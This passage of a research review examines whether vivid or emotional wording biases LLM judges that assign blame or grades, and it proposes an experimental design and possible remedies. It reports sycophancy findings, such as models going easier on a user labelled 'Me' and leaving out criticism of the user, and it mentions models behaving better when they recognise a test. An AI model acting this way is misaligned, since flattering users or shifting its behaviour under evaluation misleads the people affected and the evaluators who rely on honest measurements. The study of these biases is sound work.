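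Software may also rewrite the account before a moderator sees it. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI agent interviews people whose intimate pictures someone has shared online, then drafts a formal report. In a sample report, the description of the incident gives the date, the app, the contact who shared the pictures and the survivor's suspicion of an ex-partner, but not how the survivor felt. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) covers language models that help people report illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Raters judged a report's overall quality partly by its persuasiveness, which could reward a more emotional style. Two people with the same complaint could therefore submit very differently written reports because they used different tools.

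Timing may also matter. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models were more likely to accept a counterargument when a user raised it in a follow-up than when they saw both sides at once. Casual feedback also swayed them more than formal critiques did, even when the casual feedback gave no justification. So if a model rejects Ruth's report and she writes back, her reply may influence it more than the same words would have in the original file.

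### Changing who speaks

Several audits keep the disputed content fixed, or nearly fixed, and change the people involved. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) compares how commercial moderation services handle hate speech against different groups, and reports that they remove too much in some cases and too little in others. That comparison varies who the victim is, while Ruth's two reports differ only in how she describes what happened to her.

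*Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, by Farzi, Dietz and Carton, is the closest audit to a reported dispute. It used arguments between Wikipedia editors in which people had marked the personal attacks, and kept only conversations with exactly one attack, which always came in the last message. The researchers replaced one editor's username with "Me" and left the messages unchanged. GPT-4.1 mini and three small open models then answered three questions about each conversation. The question closest to blame asked whose behaviour was more problematic. It had no labelled answers, so the researchers counted how often a model chose the attacker.

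| Question | Usernames only | Attacker is "Me" | Another editor is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it end in a personal attack? (yes) | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| Who made the attack? (the attacker) | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| Whose behaviour was more problematic? (the attacker) | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% |

The label hardly affected whether the models noticed an attack, but it changed blame by 12 points between the last two columns. When the models couldn't see the attacking message and had to judge from the earlier conversation, the gap grew to 16.5 points, which suggests that framing matters more when there is less evidence.

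Calling the attacker "Me" cut blame by about 20 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 18 in Qwen2.5 7B, but by only 3 in Mistral 7B and 2 in GPT-4.1 mini. The results may therefore be weak evidence about the strongest current models.

Farzi and colleagues also report that 40.6% of the blame verdicts that had picked the attacker switched to someone else when the attacking message was hidden and the attacker became "Me". Part of that is probably noise, because 17.1% of correct answers to the yes-or-no question also changed under the same conditions, even though the overall share of "yes" answers moved by only 0.2 points. The shifts in the averages are therefore safer evidence.

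Being labelled "Me" may help a victim less than it helps an attacker. In two-person arguments, labelling the other editor "Me" improved identification of the attacker by 13.1 points, but the gain disappeared with six people. A model that merely avoids accusing "Me" gets two-person arguments right because only one other person is left to accuse. Ruth's dispute involves two people, and even her flat report is in the first person, so it could already bias a model against the writer. This can't explain a difference between her two reports, because both use "I" or "me".

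The effect of emotion is less clear. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) had seven models evaluate the same conflicts and opinions twice, once presented as the user's own and once as a third party's. When answering the user directly, the models left out between 27.7% (Claude) and 46.3% (Llama) of the criticisms they had made of the same actions in the third-party version. Emotional context often led them to avoid giving a verdict rather than take the user's side. A moderation assistant that chats with Ruth while she files her report might be slow to mention that she had insulted the writer first. But the feelings in this experiment, as in Saim and Jiang's, are those of the person being judged, not a victim.

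*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) has a design that would suit Ruth's case better. It uses 60 disputes, each with one set of facts told from both sides. Each account appears once as "me" and once as "them", in both orders. This separates a preference for an account's content from a preference for the person asking. The study does not include plain and vivid versions of each account.

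### Emotional answers and their scores

A grader scores an answer using a rubric, or list of criteria, and sometimes a surrounding story. The answer itself can contain a victim's account, for instance when a student's essay describes an assault.

In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), a model scores answers to personality questions from 1 to 5. The prompt instructs it not to let vivid writing, wording or length affect the score, but to count "concrete behavior and specificity of experience". A detail such as Ruth's phone lying face down on the blanket is both vivid and specific, so a judge has to decide which of those qualities it is rewarding. The judge may also fail to follow these instructions.

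The standard early test of emotional tone comes from Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*. They gave six models pairs of answers to 500 maths and science questions and asked which answer was better. Then another model rewrote an answer in an emotional tone without changing its content. One sample rewrite of a sum adds that "it ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality". The robustness rate is the share of pairs on which the judge's choice stayed the same:

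| Judge | Same choice after emotional rewrite | After lengthening | On an identical repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.4% | 90.0% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| GLM-4 | 67.9% | 88.7% | 97.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 66.0% | 95.2% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65.3% | 91.5% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2 72B | 65.1% | 88.4% | 99.4% |

An emotional tone changed between a fifth and a third of the judges' choices, far more than noise or added length did. It mostly made judges less likely to choose the emotional answer, which lowered their accuracy when that answer was the better one and raised it when it was the worse one. A fearful tone had the largest effect and a cheerful tone the smallest.

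Some of this may be sound judgment. A solution that laments the cruelty of arithmetic is worse to read, and a judge asked for the better answer could fairly prefer one without the lament. But expressing fear would be appropriate in a report of harassment.

In the same framework, Ye and colleagues included a "compassion-fade" test of whether a judge changes its choice when it sees the names of well-known models instead of anonymous labels. The choice stayed the same 84 to 88% of the time, compared with 86 to 93% when the same questions were repeated unchanged, so the names had little effect. The test is unrelated to compassion fade in psychology, the drop in concern as the number of victims grows, which Raiyan tested in models.

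Later work on graders has mostly addressed other questions. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated the search for new biases. One model plants known biases in wrong answers, analyzes the judge's mistakes and its explanations for them, and proposes further biases. A proposed bias counts as confirmed if it raises the judge's error rate on a second set of questions. Across seven fairly small models, the confirmed biases raised error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Lai and colleagues single out two examples, preferences for novelty and for exact matches with a source, neither of which concerns emotion. Because any increase counts, however small, a few of the confirmed biases could be due to chance.

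Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five judges and found that formatting was the largest bias, with most preferences favouring formatted text over plain prose. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Ruth's vivid report is nearly three times as long as her flat one, so length alone might help her with one judge and hurt her with another. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that rewording a grading prompt without changing its meaning also shifted roughly 30% of scores by one point.

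Emotional appeals have also sometimes raised the scores of wrong answers, although appeals to pity failed more often than they worked (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Can You Trick the Grader?*).

### The judge's character

Developers now train models to have a particular character. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The scores differed with the judge's character, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or came from the same family.

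Trained beliefs can have a much larger effect. The UIUC Conversational AI Lab's *prior prejudice* had 15 models rate the persuasiveness of arguments on a seven-point scale. A one-sentence assertion that matched a model's training scored up to 3.4 points higher than an opposing assertion with the same structure. To test the cause, the researchers trained a model on a fictional character and produced swings of six points, the full length of the scale. The models were told to judge only the rhetoric, so telling a model to ignore Ruth's distress might not be enough either.

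Operators can also assign the judge a persona in the prompt. *SLMJury* (2026) tests small judges under several personas, including a strict reviewer who lowers the score when uncertain and a lenient teacher who rewards effort. It isn't obvious what strictness would mean in moderation, because a strict judge might treat the writer of the post more harshly or demand more evidence from Ruth.

Changing a model's character could shift its decisions on both of Ruth's reports equally, leaving the effect of vividness unchanged. It would be worrying if character and vividness interacted, so that a model trained to be warm responded to the vividness and one trained to be detached ignored it. Neither Garg nor the UIUC researchers tested for this interaction.

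### From scores to blame

In automated grading, the student who writes emotionally is the one being scored, whereas Ruth's emotional report informs a verdict on someone else. Her vivid account could lower the blame assigned to the person she reported by making her less convincing, or raise it through sympathy. We can't tell which from the grading results.

The size of the effect may not carry over from maths to blame either, because blame labels often have no right answer. Ye and colleagues found that biases had a larger effect when two answers were close in quality, which suggests that disputed cases of blame would be more vulnerable than maths. But Lai and colleagues found that errors rose most in maths, where the judges had made the fewest to begin with, though that also left the most room for an increase.

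One lesson from grading that does apply to blame is that a consistent judge can still respond to tone. The judges in the 2024 test almost always repeated their choices, but most changed about a third of them when an answer became emotional. A moderation model that gives Ruth's flat report the same verdict every time might still give her vivid report a different one.

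## How to measure whether vividness alone raises blame

Researchers could change only how vividly a text describes a victim, then ask a model how much someone else was to blame. The experiment would be quick to run, since a model can judge hundreds of cases in an afternoon. Most of the work is writing versions whose facts match and telling a small effect from noise.

### One case in five versions

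The two short heater texts are not good enough for this. The vivid one also reveals the tenant's name, sex and child, and both leave out what the landlord knew. A better plain version settles those points:

> Ruth Keller lives with her six-year-old son in a flat she rents from Paul Brandt, who lives across town with his six-year-old daughter. On 1 March she told Brandt that the heater was working badly. He promised to have it repaired that week, but he was busy and put it off. Neither knew that the heater was leaking carbon monoxide. On the night of 13 March, when both children were away, the gas poisoned Keller, who had a headache and was afraid of dying. Brandt knew nothing of this, but the same night he had his first panic attack and was afraid of dying too. Keller spent three days in hospital and recovered fully.

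The plain version already mentions Keller's headache and fear, so a vivid version can describe them without introducing them. Three of the other versions add a 25-word sentence just before the end, and one changes the ending.

| Version | Change to the plain text |
|---|---|
| Vivid victim | Adds: "Keller woke in the dark with her head pounding, terrified that she would die there and that her son would come home and find her." |
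| Neutral detail | Adds: "The building has three floors, a brick front and a laundry room in the basement, and the number 12 bus stops just across the road." |
| Vivid defendant | Adds: "Brandt woke in the dark with his heart pounding, terrified that he would die there and that his daughter would come home and find him." |
| Worse injury | Ends: "Keller spent five weeks in hospital and never recovered fully." |

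The full experiment needs a few hundred cases built this way, with different kinds of wrongdoing and with men and women in both roles. Each version should go in a separate conversation, because showing the model two together could easily reveal the purpose of the test.

The judge might blame Brandt more in the vivid version than in the plain one because of the extra text itself, since even a remark about the weather changed some verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's audit. The neutral version tests for this. If describing the laundry room raises Brandt's blame as much as describing Keller's terror does, vividness is not the cause.

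The vivid defendant version shows whether emotional prose has the same effect whoever it describes. If both emotional sentences raise Brandt's blame, the model is probably responding to the style. If Keller's sentence raises it and Brandt's lowers it, the model seems to favour whichever person's feelings the text describes most. Brandt feels panic rather than remorse because remorse would be information about his conscience. His panic also comes after the delay, so it can't excuse the delay.

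The worse injury is a positive control, a change the test should detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) takes this idea from laboratory scales, which technicians check against known weights. Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, varied the share of it that was subtly harmful, and checked that a set of test questions detected the change. In the heater experiment, a model that blames Brandt equally whether the victim spends three days or five weeks in hospital may have missed the difference, or it may not treat outcomes as relevant to blame. A few extra cases in which Brandt knew about the gas would show which, because any sensible judge should blame him more for that.

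### Checking that the facts match

Readers infer details that a text leaves out, and the feature being tested can change what they infer. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that calling an imaginary country a democracy also changed people's beliefs about where it was. Asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract did not reduce this problem. Adding background details did, but only for beliefs about those details and others closely related to them. The heater text specifies the complaint, the reason for the delay and Brandt's ignorance of the gas, but a reader of the vivid version could still infer that he had neglected other repairs.

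Models have the same problem. According to *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), changing one variable in a prompt can shift others that the prompt leaves unstated, while adding detail to prevent this can make a model give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. The paper recommends telling the model about the experimental design. That may work for simulating people, but it would spoil a test of an LLM judge, which in normal use is given one case file and no description of an experiment.

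People should therefore check the texts before any model judges them. Asking them only whether two versions are equivalent is unreliable. When two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's audit, both found the core conflict intact in every post, but one reported unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8. They agreed on whether there were unintended changes in 75% of the posts, about as often as if each had flagged the same number of posts at random.

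A better check is to give each person one version and ask factual questions, such as when Brandt learned that the heater was faulty, whether he knew about the gas, whether he could have arranged the repair sooner, and whether anyone else was in danger. If the answers differ between versions, the case needs rewriting. Someone who doesn't know the hypothesis can then compare the versions side by side and list any facts that one version adds.

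The model should answer similar questions in separate conversations, including "How serious was Keller's injury, from 0 to 100?" Dafoe and colleagues call questions whose answers should stay the same placebo tests. A higher severity rating for the vivid version would show that the model had inferred a worse injury from the same hospital stay. A change in whether the model thinks Brandt knew about the gas would be more troubling, because that is clear from the text.

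Dafoe and colleagues had more success with stories in which chance decides the feature under test. The heater file could explain that two clerks summarised the same interview with Keller and that a coin toss decided which summary to include. The model would then have no reason to treat a fuller account as a sign of worse harm. But the explanation might make the model suspicious of the summary, so this version works best as a supplementary test.

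### Working out the effect

Suppose the model rates blame from 0 to 100. These scores for four cases are invented:

| Case | Plain | Neutral detail | Vivid victim | Vivid defendant | Worse injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late heater repair | 50 | 51 | 56 | 48 | 59 |
| Icy steps left unsalted | 40 | 42 | 44 | 41 | 50 |
| Wrong allergy label | 66 | 66 | 71 | 64 | 78 |
| Gate left open, dog bite | 44 | 45 | 45 | 43 | 53 |
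| Average | 50 | 51 | 54 | 49 | 60 |

The basic measure subtracts the plain score from the vivid score in each case and averages the results, much as Sauter and Schirmer did with the probability of breaking a rule:

> vivid effect = average of (vivid victim − plain) = (6 + 4 + 5 + 1) ÷ 4 = 4 points

Neutral detail raised blame by 1 point on average, so the effect of vividness beyond that of extra text is smaller:

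> net effect = vivid effect − average of (neutral − plain) = 4 − 1 = 3 points

The net effect equals the average difference between the vivid and neutral scores, because the plain scores cancel out. The plain version is still worth running because it shows whether the vivid sentence raised blame or the neutral one lowered it.

Three points on a 100-point scale mean little by themselves. Dividing by the effect of the worse injury gives a sense of proportion:

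> severity ratio = vivid effect ÷ average of (worse injury − plain) = 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4

In this invented example, the ratio using the net effect is 0.3, so one sentence about a victim's fear adds about a third as much blame as a lasting injury. The ratio depends on how much worse the researchers made the injury, so they should always describe that change when they report the ratio. If the worse injury barely changes blame, the ratio becomes very large and meaningless, and they should leave it out.

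Many LLM judges return a label instead of a score. For these judges, a useful measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the label changes between two runs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the label changes between the plain and vivid versions in 30 of 200 cases, or 15%. Running the plain version a second time changes the label in 16 cases, so the noise floor is 8%. Both rates must compare one answer with one other answer. Adding neutral detail instead of vivid detail changes 20 labels, or 10%. Vividness then accounts for perhaps five percentage points of flips beyond those caused by extra text.

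The direction of the flips matters too. If 23 of the 30 go towards more blame and 7 towards less, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 200 experiments. A split of 15 and 15 would suggest that the model's judgments change easily, with no overall tendency to blame the landlord more.

Recording only the label the model chooses can also hide a shift. Suppose the model gives the plain text a 5% chance of "low", 55% of "medium" and 40% of "high", and the vivid text 5%, 50% and 45%. If "no" counts as 0, "low" as 33, "medium" as 67 and "high" as 100, the average score rises from about 78 to 80. At temperature zero the model would answer "medium" both times, so the data would show no change. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise for this kind of reason. When the model answers without writing out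 its reasoning and the provider reveals its token probabilities, researchers can calculate the average score from those probabilities. Otherwise they have to ask several times and average the answers.

### How many cases

Vividness will not have the same effect in every case. Suppose the differences between vivid and plain scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, meaning that they typically lie about that far from their average. Researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting a true average shift of 3 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, need about 196 cases:

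> cases = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² ÷ 3² = 7.84 × 225 ÷ 9 = 196

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 196 cases, the standard error of the average, its typical distance from the true value, is 15 ÷ √196, or about 1.07 points. A 3-point shift is 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) times that. Because the formula squares the shift, detecting a 1.5-point shift takes four times as many cases, or 784.

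If researchers put 20 cases to a model ten times each, they have 200 pairs of answers but only 20 sets of facts. Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of about 1.1 points, but the true figure is closer to 3.4 if the model answers each text much the same way every time. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error. The software library *evalci* (2026) can correct for the similar error of counting repeated answers as independent. Cases with similar facts are not fully independent either, so five stories about landlords and heaters are closer to one case than to five.

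Repeats do help in another way. Miller's full formula separates real differences between cases from randomness in the answers. Suppose that, of the 225 in the calculation above (15²), 100 comes from real differences and 125 from randomness:

> cases = 7.84 × (100 + 125 ÷ repeats) ÷ 9

With one answer per version, the study again requires 196 cases. With five, it requires 109, and no number of repeats could reduce that below 88. Five repeats would probably be worthwhile, since people have to write and check every case, while more answers from the model are easy to collect.

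A pilot study would have to find out how much of the variation in blame comes from randomness in the judge's answers and how much from real differences between cases. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that randomness in the answers usually exceeded real variation between questions. On one coding test, pairing the results and averaging repeated answers cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Those tests have right answers, so blame ratings may behave differently.

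Testing more cases doesn't remove error that comes from the choice of prompt or judge model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that left out this choice were 53 to 70% too small in two applications. In a safety test, differences between the three judge models accounted for 44% of the uncertainty, and prompt wording on its own for less than 0.5%. Researchers should therefore test several models and report each model's results separately, since an average could hide one model's strong response to vividness if the others don't respond to it.

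Testing many versions and models also increases the chance of a false positive. Under Holm's correction, one of the methods in *evalci*, the strongest of five results has to pass a 1% threshold instead of 5%, which raises the number of cases needed from 196 to about 292. Choosing one main comparison in advance, preferably vivid victim against neutral detail, avoids most of this increase.

How much a null result rules out depends on the number of cases. Suppose the measured shift is half a point. With 196 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.6 to 2.6 points, which rules out a rise of 3 points. With 30 cases, it runs from −4.9 to 5.9, which is too wide to justify reporting "no effect".

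### Fault, penalty and compensation

A model's rating of a person's fault can change without changing the outcome it recommends. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models on cases in which two patients needed the same kidney and one had, for instance, drunk heavily. On a five-point scale, the models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, compared with 4.42 for people. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other patient, while models with reasoning turned on did so in 9.4% of trials and the other models in 24.7%. Most models favoured choosing at random.

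The wording also mattered. The models were much less likely than people to say that the patient was "at fault" for not getting the kidney, although many had agreed that the patient was "responsible". The two questions used different sets of cases and different scales, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is still a good reason not to treat the words as interchangeable.

For the heater case, the model should say how much Brandt is at fault, how large a fine he deserves, and how much he owes Keller. Each question needs its own conversation, or the model may adjust one answer to match another. Hosseini and colleagues got similar results whether they asked their questions in sequence or in isolation, but that may not hold for every task.

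Compensation is a better test here than with the original pair of texts because every version mentions Keller's fear of dying. A higher award after the vivid sentence therefore can't be compensation for fear that the plain version left out. It could still reflect an inference that her fear was more intense, which the severity question may not capture. A separate rating of her distress would help detect this.

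### Refusals, ceilings and borrowed cases

A model may more often decline to assign blame, and offer sympathy instead, after reading about Keller's terror. Leaving out those answers can distort the result. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which election officials answered 70.5% of emails from senders with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of emails from senders with Latino names. Comparing how friendly the replies were would be misleading, because officials who would reply to a white sender but not to a Latino one would be counted only in the white group.

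Matched pairs reduce this problem because researchers can drop both versions of a case if the model refuses either one. But the remaining cases may be the ones in which the description had the least effect. Suppose the model refuses just ten of 200 vivid versions and scores their plain versions at 50. The missing scores could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, so they could move the average by up to 2.5 points in either direction, nearly as much as the 3-point effect the experiment is designed to detect. Researchers should report refusals for each version and show how the result changes under the most extreme assumptions about the missing scores.

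The format of the question affects refusals too. On unaltered posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models gave no verdict 21% of the time when the prompt had no instructions, but only 0.2% of the time when it asked for an explanation and then a verdict. Format changes also altered more verdicts than most edits to the stories. This does not necessarily conflict with Messing's finding that prompt wording hardly mattered, because Messing's prompts all kept the same task, answer format and level of reasoning, the kinds of things van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed.

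Using the same format for both versions of a case removes any shift that affects them equally. But the format could also change the model's sensitivity to vividness, so the experiment should use at least two formats. It should also test the judge with reasoning on and off. One of Kaplan's models gave normal answers with reasoning on, even after training in which three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. A judge tested only with reasoning on might likewise seem unaffected by Keller's terror, then respond to it when an operator turns reasoning off to save money.

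Cases with middling blame scores work best because their scores can move in both directions, whereas a landlord who already scores 97 out of 100 can gain only 3 points. Researchers can use a pilot to find such cases, but they then need to score the plain versions again in the experiment itself. A case that scored low by chance in the pilot will tend to score higher the next time, and if researchers score only the vivid version in the experiment, that increase will look like an effect of vividness.

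If a language model writes the variants, it may add facts as well as emotion. GPT-4o did this in some of the dilemmas it rewrote for Sauter and Schirmer. The model may also write in a style that a related model prefers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a Gemini model to write their variants, so they kept Gemini off the panel of judges. People could write the 25-word sentences instead, which would take a few days for 200 cases.

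The cases should also be new. A model trained on discussions of Rokia, or of the AI video of Christopher Pelkey, may repeat what commentators said. Sauter and Schirmer chose their source dilemmas partly because they were less famous than trolley problems. They found no sign of widespread discussion of the dilemmas online, but nearly all of their models had training data recent enough to include them. Keeping the cases private until the test ends is safer.

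New cases can still look like a test, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Kaplan found that the questions that looked most like tests showed no less change than the others, but could not rule out this problem. Placing some heater cases inside realistic complaint files would provide a rough check.

### Why inferred severity is not a control

An analyst who sees blame and severity ratings rise together may want to hold severity constant, to find out what vividness does "by itself". This can make a real effect disappear. Suppose the vivid sentence raises blame by 4 points and the severity rating by 8, and each extra point of perceived severity adds 0.4 points of blame. Then 3.2 of the 4 points come through severity:

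> vivid effect = through inferred severity + by other routes = (8 × 0.4) + 0.8 = 4 points

The main result should be the full 4 points of extra blame that Brandt gets in the vivid version, since Keller's hospital stay is the same in both versions. Imagining a worse injury is one of the ways a vivid description can bias a judge, so reporting only the remaining 0.8 would wrongly suggest that the description hardly matters.

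The calculation also assumes that the 0.4 is a true causal effect, which the ratings alone can't establish. Suppose the analyst compares a vivid text and a plain text from different cases, both of which the model rated 60 for severity. The plain text reached 60 without vivid description, so the injury in it is probably worse. Its wrongdoer may therefore justifiably get more blame, which would make vividness's effect on blame look smaller than it is, or even negative.

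Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) show in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that adjusting for a variable that the treatment has changed can bias a result in either direction and by any amount. They found this mistake in 35 of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014.

A better way to study this route is to change what the model can infer about the injury by adding the same medical finding to the plain and vivid versions, such as "Doctors classed the poisoning as mild and found no lasting damage." If the vivid effect then falls from 4 points to 1, most of it probably came from the model inferring a worse injury. If it stays at 4, sympathy or another route is more likely. The finding might also weaken the effect by drawing attention away from Keller's fear, so another set of cases should instead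 include an equally dry sentence from the doctors that doesn't mention how badly she was hurt.

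## Ways to reduce the effect and what they cost

If a model assigns Brandt more blame when the text describes Keller's terror, its operator can change the instructions, the input text, the order of the model's decisions or the model itself. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these changes reduces the extra blame caused by a vivid account of the same harm. The closest tests measured other effects, and several of the changes have only been proposed.

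| Remedy | Closest test | Evidence on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Warning the model about the bias | Donations | None |
| Telling the model how to reason | Donations | None for vividness |
| Telling jurors to disregard evidence | Convictions and death sentences | None on blame itself |
| Extracting the facts in neutral language | Neutral retellings of forum disputes | Retelling changed verdicts on fault, but nobody has tested it as a remedy |
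| Deciding fault first, or element by element | None | Proposal |
| Comparing two versions and referring disagreements to a person | None | Proposal |
| Activation steering | Choices to break a rule; scores for answers | Steering can change blame, but nobody has used it to remove an effect of vividness |
| Training on matched pairs | None | Proposal |

### Warning the model

Raiyan also tried to remove the models' tendency to give slightly more to a named child than to a population in need. In one experiment, the models first read a short passage explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. The passage gave the example of "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas and attracted over $700,000 in donations.

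The passage left donations to named children unchanged and cut donations to the statistical victims by 18 cents, so the gap grew from 36 to 54 cents. Raiyan likens this to what Small and colleagues found in 2007, but their participants did nearly the reverse. After a similar lesson, people gave less to the named child and no more to the statistical victims. (Raiyan's comparison of remedies also lists a fall in d from 0.35 to 0.19 for this lesson, which doesn't fit a gap that grew.)

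Nearly all the models could describe the identifiable victim effect when asked, so ignorance was not the problem. The problem may have been the passage's wording. It describes how people react without calling the reaction a mistake, and the prompt had told the models to answer "as a person would", so a model could reasonably have taken the passage as a description of how to behave. Only GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, gave less to the named child without also giving less to the others.

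In another experiment, one of three passages described the preference for the named child as irrational and instructed the model to be consistent and give money where it would do the most good. The effect size d was 0.27 after this passage, compared with 0.35 and 0.30 after the two passages that only described the research, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models gave more overall but still favoured the named child. They had also been asked to answer as a person would, which conflicts with an instruction to be more consistent than people are.

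Raiyan then tried priming, or giving the models an unrelated task first. In some runs the models solved five arithmetic problems, and in others they named the feelings that words such as "baby" and "home" gave them. On average they gave the named child $2.84 after the arithmetic and $3.35 after the feelings exercise. Donations to the statistical victims barely differed. Raiyan credits the arithmetic with reducing the effect by 84%, but that figure is relative to the feelings exercise. The experiment had no runs without an exercise, so the arithmetic may have done nothing and the feelings exercise may have raised the donations. Either way, an operator has a reason to start each case in a fresh conversation, so that an emotional exchange about one dispute can't affect the next.

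### Four kinds of reasoning

Many developers ask a model to think step by step in the hope of a more careful answer. Raiyan compared three such instructions with none, over 8,238 trials:

| Reasoning instruction | Named child | Statistics | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | +$0.17 | 0.15 |
| Standard: the situation, the donation's impact, its most effective use | $3.26 | $2.84 | +$0.42 | 0.41 |
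| Empathetic: the victims' feelings and daily lives | $3.51 | $3.22 | +$0.29 | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian: lives saved per dollar, total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

Standard chain-of-thought nearly tripled the effect. Raiyan suggests that each reasoning step adds an emotional justification that the next step builds on, but did not analyse the reasoning to check this. If that were the whole explanation, the empathetic instruction should have produced the largest gap, but it didn't. A simpler explanation is that only Rokia's text includes a promise of results, so a model told to consider its donation's impact has a reason to prefer her.

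It is also unclear how much the models reasoned. The required reply format put the donation first and the explanation last, so a model that followed it exactly chose the amount before writing any reasons, unless it had reasoned privately beforehand. The instructions may therefore have worked partly as another form of priming.

The instruction to use utilitarian reasoning closed the gap, mainly by raising donations to the statistical victims. Compared with no instruction, donations rose by 40 cents for the statistical victims and 15 cents for Rokia, the named child. But counting lives naturally favours three million children over one, so the instruction may have offset the effect of Rokia's story without weakening it.

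That push would not help Brandt. Both versions of his case have one victim, so counting victims would not distinguish them, and a judge focused on total welfare might consider which penalty would do the most good instead of whether he was at fault. A better instruction would tell the model to reason about what Brandt knew, what he was obliged to do and whether he could have done it. Nobody appears to have tested such an instruction with a vivid account.

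Some reasoning models reversed the effect in Raiyan's main experiment, which seems to contradict the result for standard chain-of-thought. DeepSeek-R1, trained specifically to reason, gave a named child 30 cents less than the statistical victims, while the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3 gave 71 cents more. Both results could hold if the content of the reasoning matters more than the amount. R1 may have compared what each donation could achieve, while other models may have elaborated on Rokia's story.

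Tak and colleagues found that with reasoning turned on, models broke the basic rules of rational choice less often and tended to pick the option with the highest expected payoff. But emotions the researchers induced also influenced them more. Reasoning may strengthen whatever consideration a model starts from, whether a calculation or a feeling.

The evidence that reasoning models reverse the effect is thin, though. R1 showed no preference at temperature zero, and R1 and V3 differ in other ways besides reasoning. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also leaned towards the statistics, but Raiyan lists both as general flagship models, and another flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, favoured the named child by 87 cents. Turning reasoning on is therefore not a dependable way to reduce the effect in an LLM judge. It barely reduced the emotional shift in Sauter and Schirmer's two-model check, and in Tak and colleagues'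 tests it tended to increase the extra blame that anger produced.

### What happens when judges instruct jurors

Courts have long told jurors to ignore some of what they have heard. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) tested this with 624 people, who read about a man who shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. Some also read about an old conviction that was inadmissible as evidence. A judge's instruction to disregard it did not lower the rate at which people found the man guilty. However, reading about the old conviction had not detectably raised that rate, so there was little effect for the instruction to reduce.

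Adding four measures to the instruction worked slightly better than the instruction alone. The defence lawyer questioned why the prosecution had mentioned the conviction, the judge explained why it was weak evidence, and jurors promised in advance to ignore such material and wrote advice for future jurors. The improvement was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.049), and the study's four groups did not differ reliably overall.

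Instructions can even backfire. In a University of Chicago project in the 1950s, mock jurors awarded more money when a judge told them to disregard the defendant's insurance than when it was mentioned without objection. Sandberg and colleagues discuss two explanations, that trying to suppress a thought keeps it in mind and that people resist being told what they may consider. It isn't known whether models react similarly, but repeating a detail in an instruction to ignore it gives the model more text about that detail.

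Other warnings to jurors have failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, whose instructions stay in the prompt while it answers. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, a judge's warning had no effect on mock jurors, and a quarter of them did not remember receiving it.

Specific instructions seem more promising. Platania and Berman (2006), in *The Moderating Effect of Judge's Instructions*, showed 166 people a simulated capital trial with a victim impact statement. Those who heard instructions specifically about victim impact evidence recommended death less often than those who heard only general ones. Sandberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which jurors convicted less often when a judge excluded a wiretap as unreliable rather than as illegally obtained. A prompt for the heater case could follow both examples: "Keller's fear that night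 is not evidence of what Brandt knew beforehand. Do not use it to decide fault."

Even a successful instruction can have a drawback. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* tested a warning about the weaknesses of eyewitness memory. Jurors relied less on weak identifications, but they became more sceptical without getting better at telling strong evidence from weak, as the title indicates. A model told to distrust emotional accounts might likewise discount a frightened tenant's warning to her landlord.

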